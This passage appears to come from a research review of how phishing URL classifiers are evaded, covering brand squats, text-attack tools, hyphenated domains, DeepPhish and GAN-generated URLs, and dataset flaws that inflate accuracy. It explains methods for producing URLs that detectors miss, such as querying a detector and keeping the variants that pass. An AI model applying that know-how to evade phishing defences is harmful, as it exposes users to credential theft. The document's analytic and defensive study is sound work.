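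These miss rates may understate the danger from an attacker who can test squats before paying for one. If each squat independently had a 37% chance of passing eXpose, the chance that at least one of ten would pass is 1 − 0.63¹⁰, or 99%. The true figure is lower because squats of the same brand tend to pass or fail together, but the attacker needs only one that works and can easily generate thousands.

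### False alarms on genuine brand pages

The classifiers raised false alarms on genuine brand pages, and all 50 labelled Netflix's login page as phishing. Nobody had edited these pages, so the errors show that the classifiers were unreliable on the sites phishers imitate even without an attack.

Sabir and colleagues traced the problem to the training data, which contained 96,693 phishing URLs and as many legitimate ones. Phishers send many similar URLs that name the same few brands, so those brand names, and words such as "login", occur often in the phishing half. The legitimate half covers so many sites that few of their names occur often enough to enter the model's vocabulary. A classifier trained on this data can learn that "netflix" and "login" suggest phishing without learning which domain belongs to Netflix.

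The false-alarm rates probably come from a small sample. The published values are all whole numbers divided by 283 or 279 (136/283, for example, is 48.06%), so each classifier seems to have labelled fewer than 300 genuine pages. That is enough to show the problem is serious, but differences of a few percentage points between models could be due to chance.

### Why the Matthews correlation fell to 0.02

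The attack caused only part of the fall in median MCC from 0.92 to 0.02, the study's headline result. The rest came from false alarms on the genuine brand pages and from a change in the proportion of malicious URLs in the test, which also affects the MCC.

The proportion of malicious URLs in the attack test isn't stated directly, but it must have been 99.21%, because a support vector machine that labelled every URL as malicious had an accuracy of 99.21%. The training data was half malicious and half benign.

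Suppose that the edits had no effect, so that a typical classifier kept a miss rate of 4% and a false-alarm rate of 2.3%. Out of 10,000 URLs with the new mix, it would label:

| | Labelled malicious | Labelled benign |
|---|---|---|
| 9,921 malicious URLs | 9,524 | 397 |
| 79 benign URLs | 2 | 77 |

The MCC would then be

(9,524 × 77 − 2 × 397) / √(9,526 × 9,921 × 79 × 474) ≈ 0.39

With an even mix of benign and malicious URLs, the same error rates give a score of 0.94. The score drops so far because benign URLs are now scarce. Of the 474 URLs labelled benign, 397 are malicious, so a benign label is usually wrong even though the classifier's error rates haven't changed.

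False alarms on brand pages lower the score further. If the miss rate stays at 4% but the false-alarm rate rises to 44%, the median for models tested on brand pages, the MCC is about 0.22. The missed squats account for only the rest of the fall, from 0.22 to 0.02.

The size of each step depends on the order of calculation, so 0.20 doesn't measure the attack's strength. It is better to apply the published error rates to an even mix, on which eXpose would score 0.15 and the n-gram model 0.14, compared with 0.97 for both on ordinary URLs. That is still a large drop, and the models have little ability to tell squats from genuine brand pages. But the drop reflects both misses and false alarms, so the change in miss rate is the clearer result.

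Seven of the 50 MCC scores aren't real measurements. They belong to the models with a separate dictionary for each part of the URL, which have a reported false-alarm rate and MCC of exactly zero. Their accuracy and miss rate add up to 100%. With no false alarms, that can happen only if the test contained no benign URLs, which would make the MCC undefined. Sabir and colleagues interpret the zeros as evidence that these models recognise genuine pages. Leaving out the seven scores barely changes the median. The best score, 0.30, came from a model that also used external features.

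### Why attacks on ordinary text rarely give usable URLs

Researchers have written many programs that fool classifiers of reviews or news articles, and these can also be tried on URLs. One of them, DeepWordBug, finds the words that most affect the classifier's answer and changes letters in them. A person can still read a review with "moovie" in it, so the attack succeeds if the classifier's answer changes. In a URL, however, changing a letter in the domain leads to a different site, which the attacker must own, and changing a slash or dot can make the address invalid.

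Sabir and colleagues tried DeepWordBug and two similar programs on four neural networks, using 1,080 legitimate URLs of popular brands. The edits changed the network's classification for 13% to 27% of the URLs, depending on the network and the program. The edited URL was still valid for 6% to 16%, and was both valid and had a deceptive host name for at most 5%. DeepWordBug met both conditions for at most 2.3%.

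Even those few weren't successful evasions, judging by how the paper describes the test. The programs skipped any URL that the model had already mislabelled, which removed the 73% to 79% of genuine pages that the models had labelled "phishing". For the rest, success meant changing a correct "benign" label to "phishing", the opposite of what a phisher wants. The test is useful mainly for showing how seldom text attacks produce a valid, deceptive address.

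Another program, TextFooler, replaces words with synonyms. It turned `hxxp://www.google[.]ae` into `hxxp://hxxp.yelp[.]ra`, which no longer imitates Google and ends in a top-level domain that doesn't exist. Replacements in the synonym attacks also included "MySpace" for "Facebook" and "Gmail" for "Office". These names may be close in meaning to a language model, but a customer won't mistake one for the other.

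### The hyphen test

Several newer papers test their models with a simpler squat, called a compound attack, which Maneriker and colleagues introduced in their URLTran paper. They split a legitimate domain into English words, join the words with hyphens, and label the result as phishing, so `bankofexample[.]com` becomes `bank-of-example[.]com`.

*PMANet* (2023) describes how the team behind GramBeddings, a neural network that reads character n-grams, extended the method. Their version uses a multilingual language model to split the domain into word pieces and inserts hyphens between them at random. The rest of the URL still comes from a legitimate page, so a classifier has little evidence except the hyphens unless it has a record of how the brand spells its domain.

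Both PMANet and *TransURL* (2023) use a test set of 80,000 legitimate URLs, 40,000 ordinary malicious ones and 40,000 hyphenated ones. In the TransURL experiment, URLNet reached 76.10% accuracy and GramBeddings 70.18%, while TransURL stayed above 90%.

Since the hyphenated URLs make up a quarter of the test, a classifier that missed all of them and got everything else right would score 75%. URLNet scored close to that, so it may have missed nearly all of them. GramBeddings scored below 75%, so it must also have mislabelled at least 7,700 of the 120,000 ordinary URLs, which suggests a problem unrelated to the attack.

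TransURL's success may come with many false alarms. *IP-Augmented Multi-Modal Malicious URL Detection* (2025) tested it on a similar set of URLs. It detected 96.58% of the malicious ones, but only 82.55% of its warnings were correct. If that test also had equal numbers of malicious and legitimate URLs, TransURL flagged about 20% of the legitimate ones. A model can do well on hyphenated squats by treating hyphens as suspicious, but it will then also flag legitimate businesses with names like `oakfield-dentist[.]example`.

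Tian, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *URL2Graph++*, report much milder effects. They compared five models by the share of malicious URLs each detected at a false-alarm rate of 1%. URLBERT, a transformer trained on URLs, detected 79.6% in the ordinary test and 61.7% in the hyphen test. The other four models' detection rates changed by less than four points, and one improved. The URL2Graph++ model fell from 80.0% to 79.3%.

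These differences are hard to interpret for two reasons. The models in the hyphen test were trained on 40,000 URLs, compared with 32,000 for those in the ordinary test, and the extra training data may have offset some of the hyphens' effect. The paper also doesn't report what share of the malicious URLs had been altered. If most were unaltered phishing URLs, a model could miss many of the hyphenated ones without its overall score falling much.

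In the hyphen test, with the larger training set and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, Tian and colleagues' model, URL2Graph++, detected 48% of malicious URLs. The language model LLaMA-2 detected 59%, and an older network called CGAN detected 66%. These figures, from their own tables, contradict their claim that URL2Graph++ beat the other models in every condition.

### Why one study found almost no effect

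Emmanuel and Oghie (2026), in *A Lightweight Hybrid MLP-Based Framework for Real-Time Phishing URL Detection*, report the most reassuring result. Their classifier is a small neural network with 16 inputs, mostly lengths, counts and ratios of characters. They applied five kinds of edit to 5,000 URLs from their test data:

| Edit | Reported detection rate |
|---|---|
| Swap characters in the domain for look-alikes | 98.7% |
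| Add random characters to a legitimate domain name | 99.1% |
| Write characters in the path and query as percent codes | 99.3% |
| Add subdomains | 98.9% |
| Add query parameters with random names | 99.0% |

The 5,000 URLs included both phishing and legitimate ones, so the test covers both disguised phishing URLs and squats on legitimate ones. Emmanuel and Oghie don't say which answer they counted as correct for an edited legitimate URL. They compare the results with their model's overall accuracy of 99.24%, which suggests that the "detection rate" is the share of correct answers. If edited legitimate URLs kept their old label, a classifier that let a squat through would have been marked correct.

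The phishing half of the sample was an easy test for this kind of model. Replacing one letter with a digit changes each count by at most one. Extra subdomains and query parameters usually make a URL look more like phishing, so a classifier that already flags it should still flag it. Emmanuel and Oghie made these edits without checking whether they lowered the model's score. An attacker who knew the 16 features would instead try to shorten the URL and remove digits and parameters.

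Sabir and colleagues tested seven models with similar inputs, 134 measurements such as character counts and entropy. One model labelled everything malicious, and the other six missed between 48% and 86% of the squats. The 98.7% is therefore not evidence that a classifier built on counts can recognise a squat, and Emmanuel and Oghie describe their robustness figures as indicative rather than definitive.

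## Can a generative model write URLs that classifiers miss?

A generative model is a program that learns from examples and produces new ones. DeepPhish, a 2018 experiment, provides the clearest evidence that such a model can write URLs a classifier misses. A detector missed 20.90% of the URLs that the model wrote in one attacker's style, compared with 0.69% of the attacker's own. But the team tested only one detector, which it had built itself. Later models, called generative adversarial networks, mostly produced lists of features or broken addresses. Published tests of URLs written by today's large language models are hard to find.

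### How DeepPhish worked

Correa Bahnsen presented the experiment, described in *DeepPhish Simulating Malicious AI*, at the Black Hat Europe security conference. The team, from the security company Cyxtera, first trained a character-level LSTM as a detector on a million phishing URLs from PhishTank and a million legitimate ones from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In cross-validation, which involves repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest, the detector missed 1.07% of phishing URLs.

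The team then searched 1,146,441 PhishTank URLs for groups that seemed to come from the same attacker. They started with a hacked website that hosted 406 phishing URLs and noted words that recurred in the paths, such as "atendimento", Portuguese for customer service. They searched the database for those words, checked the matches by eye, and found 1,009 URLs on 106 domains. A second search began with 13 URLs on another hacked site, several of which named a Canadian bank, and ended with 102 URLs on 19 domains. Each group may not be the work of a single attacker, because two criminals who bought the same ready-made phishing kit could leave the same words in their paths.

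The detector missed 0.24% of all the URLs. The team called the missed ones "effective" and trained a second LSTM, the generator, on the effective URLs of the chosen attackers. Correa Bahnsen, Torroledo Pena and colleagues (2021), in *Phishing detection enhanced through machine learning techniques*, a patent on the method, describe the training. The program joins the missed URLs into one long text and cuts it into pieces of a fixed length. For each piece, the network estimates the probability of every possible next character. Training reduces the average error

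loss = −(1/N) Σ log p(cᵢ | sᵢ)

where N is the number of pieces, sᵢ is a piece of text and cᵢ is the character that actually follows it. A correct character to which the network gave a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, and one to which it gave 0.1 adds 2.30.

To write a new URL, the program starts with a short seed, picks the next character using the network's probabilities, adds it and repeats. The patent's "degeneration parameter" makes these choices more varied. A common way to do this is to raise each probability to the power 1/T, with T above 1, and rescale the results to sum to 1. Suppose that after "/a" the network gives t a probability of 0.7, r 0.2 and n 0.1. With T = 2, these become 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, so the generator departs more often from the spelling it learned.

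The program splits the finished text wherever a new "http" begins, removes duplicates and invalid characters, and keeps only the paths. It then attaches each path to a domain the attacker has already compromised. One training URL in the slides has the path `/atendimento/menu-opcoes-fone-facil/3`. The generator's sample output is `/arendipemto/nenu-opcines-fone-facilvone/facil/Atondime`.

| | First attacker | Second attacker |
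|---|---|---|
| Phishing URLs in the group | 1,009 | 102 |
| Hacked or other domains used | 106 | 19 |
| Miss rate on the attacker's own URLs | 0.69% | 4.91% |
| Number of URLs missed, by calculation | 7 | 5 |
| Miss rate on DeepPhish's URLs | 20.90% | 36.28% |

### What the increase measures

The generator was trained on only seven URLs, which contain about 400 characters in total if they are as long as those shown in the slides. A network trained on so little text can do little except repeat it with errors, and the sample path looks like a faulty copy of the training URLs.

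Imitating those seven URLs was likely to help, because the detector had missed all of them. It missed 20.90% of the generated URLs, compared with 0.69% of the attacker's whole output and 100% of the seven that the generator imitated. A fair test would also include simpler methods, such as reusing the seven paths on the attacker's other domains or randomly changing letters in them. Correa Bahnsen reports no such comparison, so it is unclear how much the neural network added.

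The starting figure of 0.69% may also be too low. The detector's training data and the attackers' URLs both came from PhishTank, so the detector had probably trained on many of those URLs. This would explain why it missed only 0.24% of the 1.1 million URLs but 1.07% in cross-validation. DeepPhish's URLs were new to the detector, so the increase probably looks somewhat larger than it was, but the gap between 0.24% and 1.07% is far too small to explain a jump to 20.90%.

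An attacker needs access to the detector's output to collect the URLs it missed. With that access, it is simpler to write ordinary variations and keep the ones that pass. If each URL passed or failed independently, an attacker would need about 330 ordinary URLs for a 90% chance that at least one passed, compared with ten from DeepPhish. But new paths on a hacked site are free, so needing fewer URLs matters only if the detector limits or charges for queries.

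A generator would be more useful to an attacker if they could train it against a stand-in detector and then use its URLs to evade a different one. The patent mentions that an attacker could use a similar classifier as a filter, but it reports no results for a second detector.

DeepPhish changes only the path, and almost any string is a valid path once the program has removed forbidden characters. An attacker could therefore use its URLs for as long as they controlled the hacked site. However, the domains were already in PhishTank, so a blocklist that covered whole domains could stop the new URLs. The experiment also doesn't show whether a model can write good domain names, which matter more to an attacker without a hacked site.

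The garbled paths might put off some victims. A Brazilian bank customer could find "atendimento" reassuring, but "arendipemto" isn't a word. The patent defines a separate success rate, the share of URLs that steal a password, and notes that better evasion can lower this rate. The team designed the generator only for evasion and reported no test on people. In practice, the garbling may deter few victims, since many people never read the path.

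Misspelling "atendimento" may even have defeated the detector by removing a word it associated with phishing. Misspelling a brand's name seemed to have the same effect in the URLBug tests.

### The retrained detector

The team then retrained its detector to account for DeepPhish. SecurityWeek's *DeepPhish Project Shows Malicious AI is Not as Dangerous as Feared* reports that the retrained detector reduced the attack's effectiveness, but neither the article nor the patent gives the new miss rate. It could have fallen from 20.90% to 1% or only to 15%.

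A detector retrained on a generator's URLs should do well on more URLs from that generator. A harder test would let the attacker respond. The patent describes a loop that does this: the program finds URLs that the new detector misses, retrains the generator on them and then retrains the detector again. The patent reports no results from any round.

Correa Bahnsen told SecurityWeek that anti-phishing technology with AI "will always come out on top". The experiment had only one round, and its result wasn't quantified, so it can't support that claim. The article predicts that the two sides will leapfrog each other, with the advantage going to whichever has the newest algorithm. That seems more plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it either.

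### How a GAN learns to write

DeepPhish's generator had no opponent during training. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The generator, G, turns random numbers z into a sample, such as a URL. The discriminator, D, receives real and generated samples and estimates the probability that each one is real. Pham, Pham and Ta (2023), in *Evaluation of GAN-based Models for Phishing URL Classifiers*, give the standard objective:

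min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real URL and E means the average over many samples. Suppose the discriminator gives real URLs a 0.9 probability of being real and generated ones 0.2. The total is log 0.9 + log 0.8, or −0.33. If the generator improves until the discriminator can't distinguish the two, both probabilities are 0.5 and the total falls to −1.39. Training the discriminator raises the total, and training the generator lowers it.

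In a GAN's training objective, a "real" URL is one that resembles the training examples, whether or not it is benign. A GAN trained on phishing URLs therefore learns to write typical phishing URLs, which a good classifier should catch. To use a GAN for evasion, the designer has to incorporate the target classifier's outputs into training, for example by training the discriminator to imitate that classifier. The generator then learns to produce URLs that the imitation labels benign, and the original classifier may label them benign too.

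GANs were designed for images, and text is harder for them. The generator learns from how small changes in its output affect the discriminator's score. If making a pixel slightly darker makes the picture score as more realistic, training pushes the generator a little further in that direction. A character in a URL can't be changed slightly in this way. Suppose "o" would be more realistic than "c" at some position, but the generator gives "c" a probability of 0.60 and "o" 0.40, so it writes "c". Training might shift these to 0.55 and 0.45, but the generator would still write "c". The discriminator's score wouldn't change, so the generator would get no signal that the shift was an improvement.

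Designers can avoid this by giving the discriminator the probabilities instead of the chosen character. But in a real URL each character has a probability of exactly 1, so the discriminator can learn to recognise generated URLs by their fractional probabilities. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a similar obstacle throughout computer security, where inputs such as program commands are discrete and can't be changed by small amounts.

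The Wasserstein GAN (WGAN) is one of two variants designed to make training easier. It replaces the discriminator's probability with an unbounded score and trains the generator to close the gap between the average scores of real and generated samples. This gives the generator a useful training signal even when the discriminator easily separates the two.

SeqGAN avoids the need for small changes. It writes one character at a time, like DeepPhish, and treats the discriminator's verdict on the finished URL as a reward. To judge a choice partway through, it completes the URL several times and averages the results:

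Q = (1/N) Σ D(Yⁿ)

Here Y¹ to Yᴺ are the completed URLs. Characters that lead to higher averages become more likely. Pham and colleagues used eight completions for each choice, which is slow but works with text.

### GANs that write feature lists

*Bypassing Detection of URL-based Phishing Attacks Using Generative Adversarial Deep Neural Networks* (AlEroud and Karabatis, 2020) describes the best-known GAN attack on URL classifiers. The paper reports that the GAN, which attacked detectors as black boxes, was "very effective" against both simple and sophisticated models.

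Pham and colleagues report that their generator produces lists of yes-or-no features, not URLs. The features include whether the domain contains a hyphen and whether the URL contains an "https" token. The discriminator learns to imitate the detector under attack, and its feedback steers the generator towards lists that the detector labels benign.

The attacker must then find a usable URL that matches the list, which is called the inverse mapping problem. Some features are easy to change. An attacker choosing a new domain can leave out a hyphen, for example, but one who has hacked `oakfield-dentist[.]example` needs a different site if the list specifies a domain without a hyphen. The programmers of MalwareGAN provided code to AlEroud and Karabatis, but the problem is easier for malware, because an attacker can often add harmless features to a program without changing what it does.

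The attack is therefore evidence that the detectors relied on features whose values a program could learn to imitate. It doesn't show how many phishing URLs would get through. *PWDGAN* (2021) describes a similar black-box attack that used PhishTank and a list of popular sites, and it also reports evading detectors.

### GANs that write strings

Researchers have also trained GANs to write whole URLs, but mainly to help defenders. Rosenberg and colleagues classify a 2018 system by Anand and colleagues as a way to produce extra training data. In *Robust URL Classification With Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), Trevisan and Drago trained a separate GAN for each of four kinds of URL they wanted to recognise in network traffic: video streams, firewall updates, Windows updates and Tidserv malware traffic.

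The published samples have mostly correct host names, followed by paths with small errors. One Windows address contains the date "2017/0q", where the second part should be a month. Only Microsoft can publish at a Windows update address, so these strings would be useless to a phisher even without the errors.

The generated malware URLs are worse. The real URLs used the domain `wuptywcj[.]cn`. One generated host name is `wuptywcj.cnocom`, which has no valid top-level domain, and another is `wwuptywcj.cn[.]mom`, which belongs to whoever holds cn[.]mom. Neither leads to the malware's server. The GAN trained on only about 110 real Tidserv URLs, so more data would probably have helped.

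In the broadest comparison, Pham and colleagues trained a basic GAN, a DCGAN (which uses sliding filters like those in eXpose), a WGAN and a SeqGAN on a million phishing and a million benign URLs. The basic GAN and DCGAN produced mixtures of Latin, Cyrillic, Thai and other characters that nobody could use as addresses. The WGAN generated `https///ww.pur-kicirw.com/t.porg/phagene-ha`, which lacks the colon after "https". SeqGAN generated `hxxps://idanicies.hh.phoowvonter/rang_1`, whose top-level domain doesn't exist, and `speraniticesp[.]net`, which someone could register if it is free.

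The table gives the share of each model's output that contained a top-level domain, according to Pham and colleagues. The last two columns give the accuracy of two classifiers after the researchers added that model's URLs to the classifiers' training data.

| Training data | Generated URLs with a top-level domain | Random forest accuracy | LSTM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real URLs only | not applicable | 90.46% | 96.45% |
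| Plus basic GAN | 49.60% | 90.85% | 96.16% |
| Plus DCGAN | 50.68% | 90.82% | 96.39% |
| Plus WGAN | 49.42% | 90.48% | 96.53% |
| Plus SeqGAN | 92.22% | 90.28% | 96.23% |

SeqGAN was clearly the best at producing strings structured like URLs, but its 92% doesn't measure how many of them an attacker could use. Pham and colleagues split the URLs with a standard Python tool that doesn't check whether a top-level domain exists, so the figure may include endings like "phoowvonter". They also didn't check whether the domains were available or resembled any brand.

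The second measure of realism is even less informative. It is an image-similarity score applied to URLs by treating each character as a number, so the result depends on an arbitrary numbering of the alphabet. WGAN scored highest, at 0.67, although only about half of its output had a top-level domain.

Pham and colleagues measured how putting generated URLs in the training data affects a classifier's performance on real URLs. They conclude that SeqGAN's URLs are the best at deceiving classifiers overall, but testing that would require giving generated URLs to a trained classifier and counting its misses. The largest drop in performance was 0.29 percentage points, and some classifiers improved. Such small differences could come from the randomness of training, since the paper reports no repeated runs.

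SeqGAN's training also failed to reach a balance between the generator and the discriminator. The discriminator's error fell almost to zero and stayed there, so it could still tell SeqGAN's URLs from real ones. A classifier might be able to do so too if its training data included some of SeqGAN's URLs.

### Domain names for malware

GANs have done better at the simpler task of generating domain names. Some malware contains a domain generation algorithm, which produces long lists of names that the malware tries until it reaches its operator's server. Defenders use classifiers to detect these names, and researchers have trained GANs to generate names that look more ordinary.

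The DeepPhish team's patent describes one such system, DeepDGA. The share of its names that went undetected rose with each round of training, and its detector also improved. Pham and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Corley and colleagues that tested names from three kinds of GAN against five published classifiers. A form of WGAN gave the best results. *Comprehensive Survey on Adversarial Examples in Cybersecurity* (2024) covers Khaos, which combines a WGAN with a neural language model and evades several types of detector.

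A string of ordinary letters is nearly always a valid domain name, so the outputs are much easier to register than those of the GANs that generate whole URLs. They also don't need to earn anyone's trust, because software looks them up. `speraniticesp[.]net` would work for this purpose, but not for a phisher who needs a bank's customers to trust the link.

### Large language models

The string-writing experiments from 2018 to 2023 used small networks that had to learn spelling and URL syntax from scratch. A current language model would make few of the same mistakes. It can use real top-level domains, produce a likely name for a parcel company's refund page, and write plausible names in many languages.

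Researchers have mostly tested how language models can help phishers write messages and build web pages. AlKarawi and Ahmed (2026), in *AI-powered threats*, reviewed 48 studies from 2020 to 2025 and aimed to cover how language models create phishing URLs as well as emails, but the attack studies they describe concern emails, fake pages, text messages, malware and break-ins. In one, people generally found text messages by GPT-4 more convincing than those written by humans.

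Begou, Vinoy and Duda came closest to testing URLs when they used a language model to automate a whole attack. Their system cloned a website, altered its login form to capture passwords, disguised the code, registered a domain and installed the scripts. This is evidence that a model can help with every stage, including registration. But AlKarawi and Ahmed report no test of whether a URL classifier would have missed the address.

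*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Zero-shot and Few-shot Phishing URL Detection* (Hasan, 2026) claims that criminals' widespread use of generative AI has made deceptive URLs more sophisticated than ever. In support, it cites a rise of over 4,000% in phishing since 2022, but a rise in volume doesn't show who or what wrote the URLs. Hasan also says that AI-generated phishing made up only a small fraction of the attacks that got past filters in 2024.

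There is better evidence that criminals use language models to write the pages themselves. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* reports more than 17,000 AI-written phishing pages on GitBook, a service for publishing documentation. Unit 42 describes criminals who use generative AI to write phishing content and copy brands, and simple website builders to publish it in bulk. The host supplies most of the address on such services, so a criminal can automate the page and still choose the subdomain by hand.

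The nearest thing to evidence that criminals use generative models for domain names is Unit 42's work on phantom squatting. Criminals registered names that language models had also invented, though the overlap may be a coincidence. OECD's *AI-Hallucinated Domains Enable New Cyberattacks via Phantom Squatting* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, treats this as an established cause of harm, but it is an AI-generated summary of Unit 42's findings and adds no independent support.

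A language model could almost certainly write URLs that many classifiers miss, because much simpler programs already can. In the URLBug tests, URLs that left out one letter of a brand's name evaded the median classifier every time. For evasion alone, a language model therefore offers little advantage over a one-line rule.

A generative model's advantage would be writing domain names that both pass a classifier and persuade a reader. To measure this, researchers could generate the same number of names for the same brands with a model and with a simple word-joining program, keep only the names that are available to register, and run both sets through several classifiers at a fixed false-alarm rate. They would also need to show the names to people, which DeepPhish and the GAN studies did not do.

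## Why do laboratory scores overstate how well URL classifiers work?

Le, Markopoulou and Faloutsos (2010) argued in *PhishDef* that a URL's text is enough to detect phishing. They compared classifiers that used only the text with ones that also looked up the domain's registration, network and country. The text-only classifiers were 96 to 98% accurate, which Le et al. considered "sufficient for all practical purposes". The lookups improved accuracy by only about one percentage point and took an average of 1.64 seconds per phishing URL.

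Reported scores have since risen further. In 2026, Emmanuel and Oghie reported 99.24% accuracy from URL features, and Ismail and colleagues reported 99.82%. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threat Detection* (2025) reports 99.9 to 100% for three ordinary models using URL and email features, but adds that results this clean "should raise eyebrows" because the models may be relying on accidental patterns in the data. Several such patterns are common in URL datasets.

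### Home pages against full addresses

Researchers often take benign URLs from a ranking of popular sites and phishing URLs from a public feed. *Detecting Phishing sites Without Visiting them* (2022), for example, combines 12,669 sites from the Majestic Million ranking with 11,170 from PhishTank. Rankings list domain names, so the benign URLs are usually home pages like `hxxps://www.example[.]com/`. Phishing feeds list complete addresses like `hxxps://oakfield-dentist[.]example/news/login.php`. A rule that flagged every URL with a path would score almost perfectly on this data, but in a browser it would flag nearly every news article and product page.

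Shirazi measured part of this effect in *Unbiased Phishing Detection Using Domain Name Based Features* (2018), which also appeared as a conference paper, *Kn0w Thy Doma1n Name*. Shirazi trained classifiers on domain-name and page-content features of 1,000 home pages from the Alexa ranking and 1,000 full phishing URLs from PhishTank, then added URL length as a feature.

| Model | Accuracy without URL length | Accuracy with URL length |
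|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 94.98% | 98.46% |
| Nearest neighbours | 95.97% | 98.05% |
| Decision tree | 96.70% | 98.42% |
| Gradient boosting | 97.74% | 98.78% |

Adding that one number removed more than two-thirds of the support vector machine's errors. Shirazi attributes the gain to the dataset. Some of the gain could be real, since phishing URLs may also be longer than the URLs of benign pages people visit, but a dataset without benign paths can't separate the two explanations.

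Shirazi also tested the models on 2,013 other phishing URLs from the OpenPhish feed. Gradient boosting detected 98.21% of them without the length feature and 99.75% with it. This test couldn't reveal the problem because it contained no benign URLs, so a model that flagged every long address would have done well.

The PhishDef data probably had the same fault. Le and colleagues drew their benign URLs from the Yahoo and DMOZ web directories, which mostly listed the home pages of sites. PhishDef's features included the lengths of the path, file name and query, which are all zero or close to zero for a home page.

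The URLs people actually visit are a better source of benign examples. *PhreshPhish* (Dalton, Pargi and colleagues, 2025) used anonymized browsing records from more than six million people and search results for brands that phishers often imitate.

### Copies of the same attack

Phishers often put several pages on one site. The PhishTank addresses in the PhishDef study included `67.23.226[.]61/~sarsefil/Absa/index.html` and `67.23.226[.]61/~sarsefil/index.html`. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, a classifier can classify the test URL correctly by matching the unusual folder name `~sarsefil`.

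Random splitting makes this very likely. Suppose a campaign has k similar URLs and a researcher puts 80% of the dataset in the training set. The probability that a given test URL has at least one sibling in the training set is about

1 − 0.2ᵏ⁻¹

which is 80% for a pair and 99.8% for a group of five.

Exact copies are easy to remove, but they still get into datasets. Ismail and colleagues rejected one public dataset because 47.6% of its rows were duplicates. Emmanuel and Oghie say they removed 2,139 duplicate or malformed URLs from a dataset of 235,795, yet the sizes they give for their training and test sets add up to 235,795.

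Keeping near-copies of training examples out of the test set takes more work than removing exact duplicates. When Ismail and colleagues prepared emails for a separate text classifier, they identified each campaign by its subject line and opening words and kept all its messages on the same side of the split. They explain that random splitting would have inflated every metric. For URLs, however, they removed only exact duplicates, ignoring capitalization, and split the rest at random. The test set behind their 99.82% score may therefore include many URLs from campaigns that were also in the training set. Dalton and colleagues instead remove any test example that is too similar to a training example.

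Recognising another page from a known campaign is useful, so these easy cases belong in some tests. But a score that depends on them is poor evidence of how a classifier will handle a new campaign.

### Labels that come from URL rules

Many datasets take their labels from blocklists, and some blocklists use URL classifiers to decide what to list. Le and colleagues describe the classifier that Google used to maintain its phishing blocklist. Its features included page content, hosting information and whether the URL contained an IP address. A model trained on such a list partly learns to copy the list's rules, and agreeing with those rules raises its score when it is tested on the same list.

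The larger problem is the phishing URLs that never reach the list. For example, a blocklist might catch 90 of 100 phishing URLs with obvious warning signs but only 30 of 100 that look ordinary. A classifier that detects 98% of the obvious ones and 40% of the ordinary ones would then score 83.5% on the listed URLs but detect only 69% of all 200. The real size of this effect is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of the URLs that blocklists miss.

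Blocklists add URLs late, according to *A New Dataset and Methodology for Malicious URL Classification* (2025), so a researcher who collects labels too early will record some phishing URLs as benign.

Random labeling errors do limited harm. In the PhishDef tests, accuracy stayed at about 95% after Le and colleagues switched the labels of 5 to 10% of the URLs. But a blocklist's mistakes follow a pattern. If it regularly misses phishing pages on hacked business sites, a classifier trained on its labels will learn that such addresses are safe.

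### Famous names as evidence of phishing

Tsai, Liow and colleagues (2022), in *Toward More Generalized Malicious URL Detection Models*, examined which parts of a URL most affected URLNet's predictions. Some of the most influential words were the names of legitimate companies. In the training data, "apple" scored 0.97, "facebook" 0.89 and even "www" 0.98, on a scale from 0 (the word appears only in benign URLs) to 1 (only in malicious URLs).

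Laboratory scores reflect how people collect URLs. The benign examples in a service like VirusTotal are often URLs that somebody suspected but that turned out to be harmless. Few people submit Facebook's real login page, while phishing URLs often mention Facebook. Sabir and colleagues found that a similar imbalance caused the false alarms on genuine brand pages in the URLBug tests.

Another influential token, with a score of 0.85, was "E7", which appears in the URL codes for many Chinese characters. In one of the paper's examples, the codes spell out the Chinese for a kindergarten craft lesson. A model that treats "E7" as a warning sign would be biased against Chinese-language addresses. In their survey *From Past to Present*, Tian and colleagues say that phishing datasets mostly cover attacks on English speakers. Tests on English-language data might therefore not reveal this bias.

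Tsai and colleagues found that URL data contained far more words that appeared almost entirely in one class than a standard set of film reviews did. A model can score well by memorising these words.

### Later years and other datasets

A random split also lets a classifier train on URLs newer than those it is tested on. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) calls this temporal bias and includes it among the faults that invalidate many published results. Training on older data and testing on newer data avoids this, but requires a dataset that covers a long enough period. *Enhance the machine learning algorithm performance in phishing detection with keyword features* (2025) randomly assigns 80% of a 2016 dataset to the training set. Even splitting that dataset by date could not show how the classifier would perform in 2025.

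If the malicious and harmless samples in a dataset come from different periods, a model may also learn to recognise the period, as *TESSERACT* (2024), a study of malware classifiers, points out. Tsai and colleagues found that "2015" was one of the words most concentrated in a single class in the 2016 URL dataset. A date in a URL gives some indication of when people collected it, but little indication of whether it is malicious.

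Tsai and colleagues ran two tests with three neural networks: URLNet, an LSTM, and MalConv, which was designed for program files. In the first test, they trained the networks on VirusTotal data from 2013 to 2017 and tested them on data from 2018 and 2019. In the second, they trained them on the 2016 dataset and tested them on URLs from VirusTotal. The scores are AUCs, the probability that a model rates a random malicious URL as more suspicious than a random benign one, so guessing would score 50%.

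| Model | Same years | Later years | Same dataset | Other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URLNet | 98.2% | 69.3% | 99.8% | 67.8% |
| MalConv | 97.8% | 64.1% | 97.8% | 63.5% |
| LSTM | 98.3% | 61.6% | 99.9% | 69.1% |

In three further tests, classifiers trained on about three years of data and tested on a later year had an AUC of only 51 to 53%. The drop between datasets may be partly because VirusTotal's benign URLs are harder to classify, since it receives so many suspicious ones. This explains the drop over time less well, because both sets of URLs came from VirusTotal.

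The team then tried to stop the networks from relying on one-sided words. They added a second network to predict, from a word's vector, how often the word appeared in malicious training URLs. They adjusted the vectors to make this prediction fail while keeping them useful for classifying whole URLs. The AUC rose to about 90% for all three models, although the paper is inconsistent about which of the two tests this was. Balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of benign URLs labelled correctly, reached only 71 to 76%. The models therefore ranked URLs much better but still made many mistakes at the threshold used.

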